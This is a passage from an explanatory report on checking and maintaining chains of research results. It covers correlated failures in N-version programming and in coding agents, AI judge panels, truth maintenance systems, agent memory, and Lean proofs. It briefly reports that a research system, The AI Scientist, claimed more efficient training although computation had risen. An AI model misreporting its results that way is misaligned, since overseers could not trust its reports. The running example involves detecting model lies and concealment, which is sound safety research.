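Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to an unclear specification. About half of all faults involved two or more versions. One explanation they suggest is that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves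 the ones that many people make.

Voting still reduced failures roughly 18-fold. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several former students rejected the experiment. They objected that the programs were a class exercise written without a disciplined development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow different designs. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams had produced almost no identical faults.

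Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were used only to confirm that the versions were usable. Their versions also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Experience did not clearly prevent shared faults, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. The UCLA program was about 1,300 lines long and theirs averaged 554, so both were small by industry standards. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for different designs than their own short specification did.

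Knight and Leveson's strongest reply was that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, whereas a vote fails when versions fail on the same input for any reason. They had found that quite different faults could cause such failures, and they could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence at all. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it.

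The critics were right that better development reduces the problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later experiment with a stricter process and much more testing, after which 11 of 12 versions had no known faults. Bishop also argues that the missile task may be close to a worst case. Each condition holds if any group of radar points meets it, so a mistake about one group is hidden when another group meets the condition. Unrelated mistakes in different versions therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, where no other group hides them.

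The tenfold excess may therefore be larger than other tasks would produce. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, but later work supports the more general conclusion that independence cannot simply be assumed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reaches that conclusion, and also finds that several versions are more reliable than one, though experts dispute by how much.

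### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why keeping the teams apart does not make their failures independent. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that fail on input x. A high θ(x) means that x is a difficult input. If two versions are chosen at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

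P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If some inputs are more difficult than others, two derivations will both fail more often than independence predicts. The difference is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs each defeat half of all versions and the other 99% defeat none:

1. The average version fails on 1% × 50% = 0.5% of inputs.
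2. Independence predicts that two versions fail together on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs.
3. In fact, both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 1% × 25% = 0.25% of all inputs.

If one version fails, the input must be a difficult one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.5% to 50%. Joint failure is therefore 100 times as likely as it would be if the versions failed independently, even if the teams copied nothing from each other.

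In this example, a vote among three versions would not lower the failure rate. At least two of the three fail on half of the difficult inputs, so the vote fails on 0.5% of all inputs, the same as a single version. If 60% of versions failed on each difficult input, a vote among three would be slightly worse than one version (0.65% against 0.60%), and adding more versions would push the failure rate toward 1%. If only 20% failed, a vote among three would roughly halve the failure rate.

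The model assumes that the same inputs are difficult for every team. Bishop describes a refinement by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, in which teams use different development methods and each method has its own difficult inputs. Versions can then fail together less often than independence predicts. If a version built with one method fails only on a certain 1% of inputs, and a version built with another fails only on a different 1%, the two never fail together. A second derivation is therefore most useful when its method has different weak points from the first, as the X-ray measurement of the electron's charge did.

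### The experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
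|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number that independence predicts | About 126 | 115.36 |

One very poor version makes the agents' excess over independence look smaller, at 3.7 times against ten. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often have coincided with others by chance. The experiment found 419 joint failures among the 13 Pascal versions, when fewer than three would be expected if they failed independently.

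Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The same mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions from several AI developers. Of the 158 pairs of versions that came from different agent systems and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

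Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. These figures overstate how well voting worked, because it protected well against an unusually bad version but poorly against the common mistake. The one very poor version accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and a vote easily overrules a single bad version. Any group with two versions that never failed cannot fail either, which accounts for 10,296 of the groups without failures. Of the remaining 7,000 groups, only 1,548, or 22%, had no failures.

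One task can't show how coding agents behave in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that gain voting achieved.

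| Versions in the vote | Share of the ideal gain, all combinations | Share when one model wrote every version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Average reliability rose only from 0.88 with one version to 0.91 with five. Using different models helped most, changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 in the strongest pairing.

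Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same error of reasoning. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Most of the models were small or at least a generation old, and the stronger ones' failures were less correlated, so current frontier models might do better.

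### Models from different developers

Copies of one model may share its blind spots, and recent studies suggest that using another developer's model for the second derivation helps less than one might expect.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) reports a test of 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas a statistical model that allowed for correlation between the errors of each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The finding rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. On a broader set of questions, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same developer and 0.46 if they did not.

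Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model answered correctly. This weakens the common argument that agreement can be trusted because two mistaken researchers are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer when many are possible.

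Panels of AI reviewers have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so correlated that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

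Human judgements are correlated too, but perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Choosing a different developer can matter less than choosing an accurate model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is:

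p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

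They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The checkers separately judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses any case in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a checker trained to be consistent mostly makes this kind of error.

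### Four ways to repeat a research result

Scientists use "replication" for several different checks, which reveal different faults.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | Misreported numbers, missing files or steps | Bugs, bad data, a biased procedure |
| Write a new analysis of the same data | Bugs, and choices in the first analysis that changed the answer | Bad data, a biased procedure |
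| Repeat the experiment with the same procedure | Chance results, and damage to the first dataset | A biased procedure |
| Use a different method | Biases specific to the first method | Assumptions that both methods share |

In the running example, R1's labelling rule wrongly labels consistent concealment as ignorance. Rerunning the labelling code, or writing new code that follows the same rule, would give the same labels. The rule would also mislabel consistent concealment in fresh transcripts. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, consistent concealment is a difficult input on which every version fails. Labelling the answers by another method could reveal the fault.

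None of these checks can reveal a fault in the question. Suppose R5 is about whether the model says things it believes to be false, but the people deploying it also need to know whether it misleads users by leaving things out. Every method might correctly show that the model doesn't lie, and the decision to deploy it could still be wrong.

Faulty specifications cause the same problem in software. Bishop reviews an experiment on reactor protection in which the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Several teams can correctly implement the same mistaken requirement, which Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification". Bishop suggests introducing diversity at a higher level, for example by building a second safety system that works on a different principle.

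A research program could do something similar by telling the second agent what decision the result will inform and letting it choose what to measure. But both agents may choose much the same measurement. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses based on published papers. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models to only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. A person who restates the question from scratch may add more variety than another model would.

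### Investigating disagreements instead of voting

Flight software has to act at once, so a vote makes sense there. A research program can usually stop and find out why two results differ. Some safety systems also stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned its signals red if they disagreed. If two independent derivations are each wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time, whereas a majority vote among three is wrong 0.7% of the time. The drawback is that the two derivations disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens 9.5% of the time.

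Voting can also discard the right answer. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, engineers ran three versions side by side and examined all three whenever any of them disagreed. They found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as found only if the majority was right, and the engineers found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. The programs differed too, but Bishop thinks the procedures may explain part of the gap. If four agents find that R1's labels are sound and a fifth does not, the fifth may be the only one that used a different method.

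Even a partly independent derivation can be worthwhile for a result that much else depends on. Suppose a second agent labels R1's answers by another method, each set of labels has a 5% chance of being faulty, and the agents resolve every disagreement correctly. The chance of an undetected fault would fall from 5% to 0.25% if the two sets were independent, and to 1.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. In the earlier calculation where either R3 or R4 is enough to support R5, the chance that R5 is sound would rise from 89.8% to 93.0% with that correlation, or to 94.3% with full independence.

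## Recording dependencies and withdrawing what rested on a false result

If a second derivation shows that R1's labels are wrong, the program still has to find every result that used them and decide which to keep. Journals leave this work to individual authors, and researchers go on citing retracted papers. An automated program can do better if it records each result's dependencies as it works. Computer scientists worked out how to use such records in the 1970s and 1980s, in software called truth maintenance systems.

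### Doyle's system

A truth maintenance system runs alongside a second program, the problem solver, which does the reasoning. Whenever the problem solver draws a conclusion, it sends the truth maintenance system that conclusion and the statements it used. The truth maintenance system treats each statement as a symbol, without interpreting it, and tracks which symbols currently have support.

Jon Doyle described an early version in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). De Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS* that Doyle's system represents each statement by a node and each inference by a justification. A justification can require that some statements be accepted and that others not be. The system labels a node IN if at least one of its justifications holds, and OUT otherwise. OUT means only that the program has no current reason to accept the statement, which may still be true.

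A justification that lists statements that must not be accepted lets a program accept something by default. In the running example, the justification for R1 could be "accept R1 unless somebody finds a mistake in it". The justification for R2 would be "accept R2 if R1 is IN, unless somebody finds a mistake in R2". If the evidence from either R3 or R4 is enough for R5, R5 has two justifications, one based on each.

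Suppose an agent finds a bug in R2's code. The system relabels the nodes as follows:

1. The statement "R2 contains a mistake" becomes IN, so R2 loses its justification and becomes OUT.
2. R3 relied on R2 and has no other justification, so it becomes OUT.
3. R5 loses the justification based on R3 but keeps the one based on R4, so it stays IN.

If the agent finds the mistake in R1 instead, all five results become OUT.

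The system also has to guard against circular support. Suppose an agent adds a justification for R1 arguing that the labels must be right because the model is honest. R5 would then support R1, while R1 supports R5 through R4. If R1 later lost its original justification, R1 and R5 could keep each other IN. Doyle's system therefore requires every IN node to have support that doesn't depend on the node itself.

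The records also help to find the source of a contradiction. Suppose the agents train a model to conceal a fact, and R4's detector rates the model's answers as honest. The program's accepted claims now include both that the detector works and that it missed a known lie. Doyle's system traces the justifications back from the contradiction to the default assumptions behind it, which here are that R1 and R4 contain no mistakes. It rejects one of them, the "culprit", and relabels whatever relied on it. The search skips R2, which did not contribute to the contradiction. This narrows the possible sources of the error but does not solve Duhem's problem of knowing which assumption is false. If the system chose R4 as the culprit, R1's faulty labels would stay IN, and so would R5, through R3.

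Recording dependencies also avoids repeated work. De Kleer gives an example with three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and a slow calculation for each value. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. A program that always revises its most recent choice, and discards whatever it calculated after that choice, needs 14. A program that records dependencies needs only six, one for each value of each variable, because it can reuse an earlier result whenever that result's assumptions hold again. Similarly, if a research program withdrew R1 after a false alarm and then restored it, it would recover the other four results without rerunning them.

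### De Kleer's assumption sets

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so comparing two possibilities requires relabeling the nodes for each. De Kleer proposed storing with each node every minimal set of assumptions from which the program can derive it. De Kleer calls these sets environments.

Let a1 be the assumption that the agent produced R1 correctly, a2 the same assumption about R2, and so on up to a5. To find the supports of a new result, the system takes one support of each premise, merges them, and adds the assumption for the new step. It repeats this for every combination and discards any set that contains a smaller set that is also sufficient.

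| Result | Derived from | Minimal supports |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | a1 | {a1} |
| R2 | R1 and a2 | {a1, a2} |
| R3 | R2 and a3 | {a1, a2, a3} |
| R4 | R1 and a4 | {a1, a4} |
| R5 | R3 and a5, or R4 and a5 | {a1, a2, a3, a5} and {a1, a4, a5} |

A result survives a withdrawal if at least one of its supports does not contain the withdrawn assumption. Withdrawing a2 removes R5's larger support but leaves {a1, a4, a5}, so R5 survives. Withdrawing a1 removes both supports, so R5 is withdrawn too. Withdrawing a5 has the same effect, because neither line of evidence can make up for a mistake in R5's own reasoning. The program can check whether R5 would survive the loss of an assumption before anything has gone wrong, by looking for that assumption in two short lists.

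The system also records sets of assumptions that cannot all be true, which de Kleer calls nogoods. Suppose R2's detector classifies an answer as a lie and R4's classifies it as honest. If a correctly made detector never errs, at least one of a1, a2 and a4 must be false. The system stores {a1, a2, a4} as a nogood and discards any support that contains all three. Neither of R5's supports contains all three, so R5 keeps both. But if an agent had combined the two detectors into a sixth result, that result would depend on all three and lose its only support. The agents could still use either detector alone while they investigated.

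De Kleer recommends attaching an assumption to every inference that somebody might later withdraw. Erasing an inference directly is slow, because the system has to recompute the supports of everything that used it and may have to revoke some nogoods (sets of assumptions recorded as contradictory). Declaring the attached assumption false avoids this work.

n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, but the system stores only the minimal ones, and de Kleer considered it practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions. The number of supports can still grow quickly. A conclusion that needs ten results, each with two separate supports, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, supports.

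### What language models do without such a record

A language model often has the premises in its context, so it might be able to do all this without special software. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. After the model answers, the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, who has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

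The models were 100% accurate before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. They often dropped a conclusion because one reason for it had been withdrawn. A research agent with this habit would abandon R5 when R2 failed, even though R4 still supported it.

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests and let the models reason briefly before answering. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

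| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay: answer only | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: answer only | Should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| Logic puzzles (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

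When the answer should have stayed the same, reasoning helped on every task, but the models still got a quarter of the candidate questions wrong. In some of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two.

Instructions helped less. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on unchanged answers by 8.6 percentage points on the candidate task, but by only 3.2 on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on a task had a far larger effect, raising accuracy on its unchanged answers by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the candidate task. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of one task rather than a general skill.

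These models gave up correct answers too easily, whereas models in the experiments described earlier stuck to claims they had already made. Perhaps this is because Park and colleagues' models received an explicit withdrawal, which they could have taken as a hint that their answer was wrong. A research agent could therefore both keep a false result that nobody has questioned and drop a sound one when somebody withdraws one of its premises.

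Stronger models can trace dependencies well when given the links. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, asked GPT-4o which steps in a chain of reasoning would lose support if a given premise were withdrawn. Given only the chain, about 550 tokens, the model listed exactly the right steps for all 64 chains. Given a 51,000-token outline of the whole case, it did so for 61 and listed one extra step for each of the other three. An ordinary program can follow recorded links without such errors, but recording the right links is harder.

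### Systems that keep the record for agents

In He and colleagues' own system, a language model reads each turn of a conversation, classifies it (for instance as an observation, a hypothesis or a revision), and notes which earlier claims it relies on. A conventional program stores these links. When somebody withdraws a premise, the program follows the links to find everything that relied on it, directly or indirectly. This search found all the dependents in each of the 64 chains, compared with only 13 when it stopped at direct dependents. It takes less than a microsecond even after 2,000 turns.

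Tracking which facts still hold can greatly improve accuracy. He and colleagues tested five models on questions that required combining several facts, including some that later facts had replaced. The models got 4–13% right when they searched the original text and 64–74% when they used the dependency record. In that comparison, the benchmark supplied the updates in a structured form.

The model that reads the text can introduce errors. In a scripted conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 63% of turns exactly right with the most helpful prompt, but only 30% of the turns that changed a claim's status or introduced a new possibility. GPT-4o's figures were 52% and 50%. The conversation had only 13 turns, and newer models may do better. In a benchmark where changes were stated plainly, GPT-4o recorded the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. Research papers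 often state less plainly which earlier result they contradict.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's long-term memory. Suppose an agent has planned a trip around a hotel and then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the memory "the hotel has rooms" as superseded, marks the claim based on it as needing verification, and keeps the resulting decision only as history. It deletes nothing, because the agent may later need to explain why it made the decision. A comparison system that had a model rewrite outdated memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

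PACMI made 3 errors in 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But Wang and colleagues supplied it with the correct dependency links, which the alternatives did not have. When they switched off propagation along those links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case contained only six earlier memories, and the model that wrote the answers usually received the new evidence anyway. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption. Propagation might matter more in an archive of thousands of results, of which an agent reads only a few, but nobody has tested PACMI at that scale.

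A change can undermine an earlier result even when no one refers to that result again. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that changes its destination after one member has recommended a train. The recommendation is now useless, but no later message says so. When an agent rejoins a team after an absence, TRACE lists events that might have undermined each of the agent's memories, then has a model decide whether they did.

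TRACE brought no consistent benefit when it was explicit what each update replaced. When this was implicit, TRACE reached 52% accuracy with a Qwen model and 89% with Gemini 3 Flash, against 30% and 70% for the best alternative with each model. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the less token-intensive methods. In a smaller test, a method that reconciles its memories whenever it stores new information reached 81%, against 59% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's accuracy also fell from 73% to 43% as absences lengthened.

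PACMI and *Grounded Continuation* both handle alternative supports less well than de Kleer's system. PACMI downgrades everything that depends on a withdrawn memory without looking for other support, so a fault in R2 would downgrade R5 even if R4 were sound. *Grounded Continuation* accepts a claim only if every support recorded for it still stands, which has the same effect if R5 lists both R3 and R4. An agent could avoid this by recording R5 twice, once for each line of evidence.

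### Linking claims to their evidence

Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents should link every key claim in a paper to the specific evidence for it. Tools such as MLflow and DVC already track the data, code and files of each experiment, which helps people repeat a workflow, but they do not record which result supports which claim.

In one experiment, a research system called The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining its accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computation, and the paper still reported more efficient training. The experiment's log could be complete and correct even though this claim was false. A link from the efficiency claim to the computation measurements would have exposed the contradiction.

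Rasheed and colleagues propose judging such records by how many claims have recorded evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether conflicting evidence is visible, and how much work an audit takes. A high share of claims with evidence means little by itself. They describe a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. With wrong links like these, withdrawing a cited paper would cast doubt on claims that never depended on it, and claims would stay in place after their real sources were withdrawn.

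### Missing links

Agents can use a dependency record to withdraw a result only if the record includes the assumption that failed. De Kleer warned that the designer of a problem solver can find it difficult to decide which assumptions to create. Suppose that R2 and R4 use the same scoring script and nobody records it. If an agent finds that R2's scores are wrong and withdraws a2, the record still shows R5 as supported by {a1, a4, a5}. But if the bug is in the shared script, R4 is wrong too, and R5 no longer has that support.

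Software can prevent some of these omissions by logging every file and code library that an experiment opens. The log would reveal the shared script, but not a shared idea, such as a mistaken view of what counts as an honest answer.

Many links will have to come from a language model, possibly the same one that did the research. If it missed R4's dependence on R1 when writing R5, it may miss it again when drawing the dependency graph. Xiong and colleagues note that missed dependencies let outdated information through, while an overly broad check discards useful information.

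The best rule for withdrawing results depends on how common missing links are. Suppose the record correctly shows that R3 and R4 each support R5, but a model independently misses each of the three earlier links (R1 to R2, R2 to R3, and R1 to R4) 10% of the time. When the program withdraws R1, it should also withdraw R5. Under de Kleer's rule, it does so only if all three links are present, because any missing link makes one line of evidence look intact. The probability that all three are present is 0.9³, or 73%. Under PACMI's rule, the program downgrades R5 if the withdrawal reaches it by either route, which happens 98% of the time.

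PACMI's rule is therefore safer when the links are unreliable, though it also casts doubt on many sound results. A program could combine the two rules by marking everything downstream as needing verification, then restoring a result once somebody confirms that its remaining support does not share the fault.

### Partial doubt

The labels IN and OUT do not record degrees of confidence. By the earlier calculation, withdrawing a2 lowers R5's chance of being sound from 89.8% to 85.7%, but R5 is IN both before and after the withdrawal. A conclusion at the end of a long chain can be IN even when it is probably unsound.

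A program also has to decide how much doubt justifies a withdrawal. Suppose a spot check raises the chance that R1 is faulty from 5% to 30%, which lowers the chance that R5 is sound from 89.8% to 66%. If the program withdraws only results that are more likely faulty than sound, nothing in the record changes. PACMI's "needs verification" state allows a warning but does not show how serious the doubt is. A Bayesian network would show this if someone could supply realistic probabilities.

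### The cost of redoing work

Software developers face a simpler version of this problem whenever they edit a program. A build system such as Make has a list of the files that each part of the program depends on. When a developer changes a file, the build system rebuilds only the parts that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Some build systems also stop early if a rebuilt part is identical to the old one. A research program could do something similar after correcting R1. If the retrained detector in R2 gave the same verdicts as before, nobody would need to rerun R3.

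Rebuilding software is usually quick and, with the same inputs, should give an equivalent result. Rerunning research can take days, and training a model twice on the same data can give slightly different results. A research program therefore needs a rule for how large a difference counts as a change. It also needs people or agents to redo the steps that involve judgement, such as deciding which answers are lies.

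Maintaining the record takes extra computation. The system built by He and colleagues used 96,600 tokens to process a 6,000-token stream of facts, though it saved that many tokens after about 16 questions because each later question needed a shorter prompt. Wang and colleagues report that PACMI made four times as many supporting calls to a language model as the method with the next most calls. Such records are more worthwhile for results that many agents will use than for results that nobody may look at again.

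Redoing the work may take much more computing. If R3 involved 150 half-hour training runs, repeating them all would take 75 hours. If the agents had saved the trained models, they could rescore them with the corrected detector instead, but this would only partly repair R3. The agents chose each new method after seeing how earlier ones scored, so with correct scores they might have tried different methods.

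Choosing the order of the repairs can save work. After correcting R1's labels, the program could redo R4 first, because it takes only one new detector. If that detector finds that the model lies, the program has good reason to reject R5 before spending 75 hours on R3. If it finds no lies, R5 has one repaired line of evidence, and the program can decide whether redoing R3 is worth the time.

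## Machine-checked proofs as a foundation to build on

A dependency record limits the damage after a premise fails. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a research program can often keep false premises out, because a computer can check every step of an argument before anyone builds on it. Software that does this is called a proof assistant. The best-known AI-written proofs of 2026 use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013.

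### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, both written as code. LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function in an ordinary program. The hypotheses are the function's inputs, the conclusion is the type of its output, and the proof is the code that produces the output.

In Lean, authors usually write only an outline of the proof, and a large program called the elaborator fills in the missing steps. A much smaller program, the proof kernel, then checks every step against Lean's rules. A mistake in the elaborator does not endanger the result, because the kernel should reject any faulty step.

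Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three, including the axiom of choice. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether the theorem, or any result it directly or indirectly relies on, uses "sorry".

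The following example, in ordinary language, shows how a lemma (a result that helps to prove others) becomes a premise:

1. Definition: a whole number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.
2. Lemma: if a and b are even, so is a + b. Proof: if a = j + j and b = k + k, then a + b = (j + k) + (j + k).
3. Theorem: if a, b and c are even, so is a + b + c. Proof: the lemma shows that a + b is even. Applying it again, to a + b and c, shows that the whole sum is even.

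When the kernel checks the theorem, it checks that each use of the lemma comes with the required proofs that both numbers are even. It does not repeat the lemma's own proof. If an agent applied the lemma to a number it had not proved to be even, the kernel would reject the theorem.

### Why logical errors do not build up

In the chain formula, every result adds its own chance of a mistake. Lean normally rejects a faulty step before it can become a premise. The remaining logical risk is a bug in the kernel, and all results share that risk however long the chain is. If there were a 0.1% chance that such a bug had let a mistake into a library, a theorem that depends on 100 lemmas would have at least a 99.9% chance of being logically sound, compared with 36.6% for a chain of 100 unchecked results with a 1% error rate each.

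The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much machine checking matters. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote it with the AI model Claude and released it in November 2026. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean code. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the proof would have about a one-in-35-million chance of containing none.

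Lean also tracks which theorems depend on unproved steps. An agent's guess is often recorded as fact in summaries and memory files, but a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, shows up in the list of axioms of every theorem that depends on it. Agents can therefore build on an unproved lemma without losing track of the gap. Large projects use this to divide their work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem that maps every formal statement and its dependencies. Volunteers with a few hours to spare each tried to prove one statement.

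### What people still have to trust

| Part | How it could fail | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A programming mistake lets it accept an invalid step | Run the proof through separately written kernels |
| Axioms | They contradict one another, or an author adds one that assumes the result | List the axioms behind the theorem |
| Definitions | A term does not have its usual meaning | Read them, and prove simple known facts about them |
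| Match with the intended claim | The formal theorem is weaker than the paper's claim, or different from it | Compare the two statements |

Lean's standard axioms are a small part of the risk. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) explains that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if standard set theory plus an extra assumption about infinitely many very large infinite sets is also free of contradiction. Lean therefore relies on slightly more than the usual foundation of mathematics.

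Definitions are a more practical concern. Suppose the definition in the even-number example accidentally lets k be a fraction. The lemma and the theorem still hold, and the kernel accepts the same proofs. But every whole number is now even, including 3, which equals 1.5 + 1.5. An agent could then prove that every school class has an even number of pupils. Each step would be valid, but everything built on the definition would mislead anyone who read "even" in its usual sense. Trying to prove that 3 is not even would expose the mistake, because no proof would compile.

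In September 2026, a review found a related problem in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous open problems. According to the review, the formal versions of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, and the Yang–Mills problem, from mathematical physics, rely on objects whose stated properties do not fully specify them. The maintainers marked both statements as incomplete, and neither is a valid target for a proof until somebody rewrites it.

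The meaning of the final theorem depends only on the definitions that its statement uses, directly or indirectly, which makes the reading more manageable. A definition used only in the proof can differ from the textbook's without making the theorem false, because the kernel has checked that the proof works with the definition as written. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is spread across hundreds of papers. According to Xena, the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that the statement depends on.

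Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If the definition of one of the listed groups were wrong, the list would probably be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. This argument doesn't cover mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, as the fraction did in the even-number example.

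### OpenAI's 722 papers and Buzzard's tests

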